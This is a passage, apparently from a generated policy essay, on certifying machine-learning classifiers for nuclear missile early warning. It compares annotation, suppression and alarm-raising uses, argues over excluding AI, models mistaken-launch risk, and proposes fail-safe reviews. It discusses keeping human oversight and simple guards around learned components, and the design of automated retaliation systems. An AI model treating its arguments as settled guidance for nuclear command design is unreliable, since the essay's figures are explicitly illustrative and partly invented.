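| Raise an alarm: report a track that existing rules would dismiss | A false warning | About eight false alarms a year |

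The range for annotation is only illustrative, because it comes from the rates at which civilians and cadets accepted wrong advice. The comparison between the options is more dependable than the figures. Letting the classifier suppress alarms removes the officer as a check, and letting it raise them means that any harmless event it misclassifies can cause a false alarm.

Suppression would save the most work, taking about 5,200 tracks a month off the screen and leaving 1,300. With annotation, officers would still have all 6,500 to look at, although the labels could help them decide which to examine first. Under pressure, they might begin to skip the labelled ones. Annotation would then have become suppression without anyone approving it, so the logging required by the second claim would have to continue after certification.

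A missing label can also mislead. Only about five of the 1,300 unlabeled tracks would be real launches, so an officer who took a missing label as confirmation of a missile would nearly always be wrong.

Allowing the classifier to raise an alarm could reveal a faint missile that existing rules would miss, a benefit the other powers lack. A certifier could let the classifier flag a track for an officer to review but not start an emergency conference by itself.

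On this evidence, a certifier could reasonably approve annotation for small numbers of launches, with a certificate that expires when the satellites change. Suppression would need much stronger evidence about missed launches than 600 recordings can provide. Even annotation carries some risk, because an attack by a single missile would fall within the declared conditions and might receive the wrong label.

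### The case for certifying narrow uses

Supporters of adapted standards would accept this kind of limited approval. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* ties confidence to a defined scope, and the US and European aviation regulators have started with functions whose failure would do limited harm. The supporters' best argument is that certification has always applied to a stated use. A developer may be able to show that a classifier is safe for one job, with other safeguards in place, even if they cannot show that it is reliable in general.

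*AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) supports part of this position, arguing that attention has shifted from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI" when it should move in the opposite direction. The infrared safety case follows this advice, since it depends more on the officer, the monitoring software and the remaining displays than on the model.

Limits set in peacetime may not hold in a crisis. US Strategic Command's 2011 instruction lets a site commander, in a crisis or war, drop one of the two actions needed to release a missile report. A commander short of staff might likewise let a classifier suppress tracks even if it was certified only to annotate them. An attacker also has no reason to stay within the conditions the developers declared.

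Supporters can reply that engineers can build some limits into the software. A classifier with no connection to the alarm cannot set it off, even if a commander wants it to. The declared conditions also don't have to include every attack, if the system returns to its older methods outside them. This reply is convincing for technical limits but weaker for human ones, because no software can stop officers from gradually trusting the labels more than the certifier intended.

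### The case for keeping AI out

Daryl Kimball, executive director of the Arms Control Association, comes close to the opposite position. In a speech to a gathering of Nobel laureates, published by the association as *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), he warned that AI in nuclear operations would probably increase the risk of miscalculation. He argued that faster processing, however attractive, could undermine human oversight of major decisions and the plans behind them. He criticised the "unconstrained" introduction of AI, which stops short of calling for a complete ban.

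*Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) provides a stronger technical argument for exclusion, though it does not draw that conclusion. It observes that many AI systems build their picture of the world through machine learning, and that by the standards of traditional safety engineering, nobody can assure that this picture is accurate. A missile classifier has this problem. If testing would take decades and no engineer can fully understand the model, a certifier may never have enough evidence to approve it for a critical role.

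However, this standard would also have excluded the old systems if applied consistently. Neither the 427M nor Oko had decades of clean testing behind it, and both gave false warnings. Defenders of exclusion can answer that engineers could read the old software, find a fault and correct it. Engineers can understand a simple check on outgoing messages almost completely, which they cannot do with a trained network. That is a good reason to prefer simple software wherever it can do the job, but such software does not help with thousands of ambiguous tracks that simple rules cannot sort.

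Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, propose instead surrounding learned components with simpler, well-understood "guards" and using diverse components to reduce the trust placed in any one of them. In a self-driving car, a guard may itself need machine learning to recognise other vehicles, but the guard in the infrared example does not, because ordinary calculations can provide the positions of the sun and the satellite.

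Excluding AI would also be hard to enforce. Kimball quotes the current head of Strategic Command as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission", including interpreting large amounts of data. But Scharre and Depp describe nuclear AI as a low priority at the Pentagon. Both could be right if Strategic Command uses AI mainly for analysis and planning. A ban limited to the warning system would leave those uses in place, and their results could still affect how leaders understood a warning.

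### The cost of leaving AI out

Excluding AI also leaves in place the errors it might have prevented. Agahi cautiously makes this case, noting that people may struggle to process growing amounts of sensor data in a crisis. A certifier who rejects a classifier for lack of evidence keeps the present system, which has its own error rate. A fair comparison would test both on the same recorded events, with the same officers, and count what each missed.

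Correll, who leads Strategic Command, wants the Pentagon to adopt AI for "decision and warfighting advantage", according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*. In his answers to the Senate, he supported adding data from less traditional sensors, which he expected to make warnings more accurate. He promised rigorous oversight of the warning system's operational certification, but he did not explain in either statement what tests a learned component would have to pass.

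The old incidents are weak support for adopting AI, because most of them had simpler remedies than machine learning, and a government can replace 1980-era equipment without using AI. Supporters can reply that these remedies barely reduce the large number of false tracks that appear every day. The benefit they can show is therefore less work for officers, and nobody has published evidence that this would lead to fewer serious false warnings.

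Better detection would also not explain why someone had launched a rocket, which was the question in the Norwegian case of 1995. Agahi, citing a 2025 paper from SIPRI, a Stockholm peace research institute, warns that AI-generated assessments could influence decisions without accounting for important information or uncertainty. Peters (2026), in *AI in the nuclear fight?*, thinks AI could help people understand how a conflict might escalate, but insists that a computer must not make the decision to use nuclear weapons. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, argues that keeping a person in charge does not remove the dangers.

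### Network design and launch policy

Podvig thinks the choice between AI and older technology matters less than the design of the command network and the assumptions behind its procedures, such as the belief that an attack could come at any minute. His best example is the line-check messages of 1980, which gave the system a new way to fail. A certifier who examined only the communications chip could have approved it as reliable and missed the danger in the message format.

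A simple formula shows why launch policy could matter more than the quality of any component:

yearly chance of a mistaken launch = *f* × *e* × *d*

The chance of a mistaken launch in a year is about *f* × *e* × *d*, where *f* is the number of serious false warnings a year, *e* is the chance that officers and leaders believe one, and *d* is the chance that leaders who believe it will launch before any warhead has exploded. Suppose *f* is 2.7, as in 1979 and 1980, and the other two have invented values of 1 in 1,000 for *e* and 1 in 10 for *d*. The chance of a mistaken launch is then about 1 in 3,700 a year.

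If leaders changed their plans so that *d* fell to 1 in 1,000, the chance would fall a hundredfold. Better technology could have the same effect by reducing serious false warnings to one every 37 years, but testers would need about 110 years without a failure to demonstrate that rate. Changing the plans would also protect against faults that nobody had foreseen.

Governments could reduce *d* by dropping plans to launch on warning alone, or by keeping some missiles hours away from being ready to launch. A promise not to use nuclear weapons first would not be enough, because leaders who believed a false warning would think the other side had already fired.

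The formula leaves out the risk that a less ready force might invite a real attack. Correll told the Senate that he opposed lowering the alert level of land-based missiles. He called them the most responsive part of the US nuclear force and argued that they discourage any attack short of a full-scale one. This is a serious argument against taking missiles off alert, but it does not settle whether leaders should fire them on warning. A president could keep the missiles ready but plan to wait, relying on submarines at sea to retaliate if the silos are destroyed. But an opponent might doubt that the president would wait, and the president could abandon the policy in a crisis.

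Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have called for an American "dead hand", a system to guarantee retaliation even if an attack killed the country's leaders (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*). The Soviet version, Perimeter, monitored for a nuclear attack on Soviet territory. If it could not reach the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to a lower-level official, so a person was still involved in the decision.

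Schwartz and Horowitz also ran a survey experiment that asked British members of parliament and the public about a Russian invasion of Estonia in which Russia threatened a nuclear attack on NATO countries that came to Estonia's aid. Respondents found the threat more credible, and were more willing to back down, when Russia had automated it. A government might therefore want automation because it frightens opponents, even if it made mistakes more likely. In a fully automatic system, *d* would be close to 1 and no officer could disbelieve a warning, so the evidence about false warnings would have to be far stronger than for the infrared filter.

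Component standards would be necessary even with a perfect launch policy. Bombers would still take off and leaders would move to safety on warning, and the other side might notice both and respond. Governments can use launch policy to reduce the harm from a false warning and component standards to reduce the number of false warnings.

### Fail-safe reviews

In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative called for a new kind of review that would cover the network as well as its parts. It wants every country with nuclear weapons to conduct fail-safe reviews with AI specifically in mind. It defines these as comprehensive, independent and periodic checks that nuclear and related systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use.

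Such a review would have a wider scope than certification. A certifier might approve the infrared filter for annotation and separately approve a language model for intelligence summaries. A fail-safe review could examine what happens when the filter leaves a track unlabelled and the language model's summary indicates that an attack is likely. It could also reveal that both systems depend on the same data. Because the reviews are periodic, they could detect gradual changes, such as officers no longer opening the labelled tracks.

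The history of the 427M gives some reason for doubt, because independent reviewers found serious weaknesses before the June alarms but could not make anyone correct them. An Air Force review group recommended in 1977 that a single manager take charge of the system's contracts, but the office responsible for them rejected the idea. GAO reported on NORAD's warning systems three times between September 1978 and March 1980, and in 1981 it was still asking for a reliable power supply and for NORAD to be exempted from using the standard military computers. A fail-safe review would be more useful if a critical finding automatically suspended a certificate until someone had dealt with the problem.

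Finding reviewers would also be hard. The Nuclear Threat Initiative points out that the people who build the most advanced AI models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI. A review team would need both groups, and the AI specialists would need access to secret systems while remaining independent of the systems' suppliers.

International agreements could require some of these safeguards. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that cooperative agreements must turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. Governments might agree, for example, to keep sensor displays separate from AI assessments or to hold regular reviews. They could probably exchange descriptions of their procedures more easily than inspect each other's warning software.

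### How far history can guide certification

These requirements all come from a small, uneven record. The incidents described above include about nine serious false warnings between 1960 and 1995, all in American, Soviet or Russian systems. The American cases of 1979 and 1980 dominate the record because Congress investigated them and archivists later obtained the documents. Other nuclear-armed countries may have had similar or different failures without anyone outside knowing. The record is good evidence that certain failures can happen, but we can't reliably infer from it how often they happen or which kind is most common.

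The fact that no false warning led to war is also weak evidence that the risk was low. If each of nine warnings had carried a 28 per cent chance of causing a nuclear launch, there would still have been a 5 per cent chance that none of them caused one. Survivorship bias weakens the evidence further. If one of these warnings had led to a full-scale nuclear war, there might be nobody to study the record, so anyone able to study it was always likely to find that people had caught every error in time.

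The same problem affects judgements about the officers. Because no nuclear missile attack has ever taken place, an officer who rejected every warning without looking at the evidence would always have been right. The incidents therefore cannot show whether an officer used good judgement or habitually disbelieved warnings, and they provide almost no guidance on how to avoid missing a real attack. Six of the seven requirements in the table are mainly meant to prevent, expose or record false output. A certifier would need other evidence, mainly from test launches and exercises, that these safeguards would not delay or block a true warning.

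Modern warning centres do not use the 427M's computers, and their equipment probably detects altered messages far better, so an exact repeat of June 1980 is unlikely. But modern systems still need test data that resemble real data, and developers still cannot test every condition in advance. The requirements based on these continuing problems remain more relevant than the particular repairs.

A system that met all seven requirements could still fail in a new way, because each later incident needed a remedy that the earlier ones had not suggested. The failure of November 1979 suggested using a separate test computer, but that would not have prevented the altered messages of June 1980. The error checks that NORAD added after June would not have prevented the Soviet alarm of 1983, and a second satellite view of the American missile fields did not stop the Norwegian rocket from causing an alert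 in 1995.

Independent information did better than any of these repairs. Officers had direct sensor displays before November 1979, and those displays exposed two faults that nobody had predicted. If a certifier could enforce only one of the seven requirements, the strongest candidate would be the sensor channel that bypasses the learned component.
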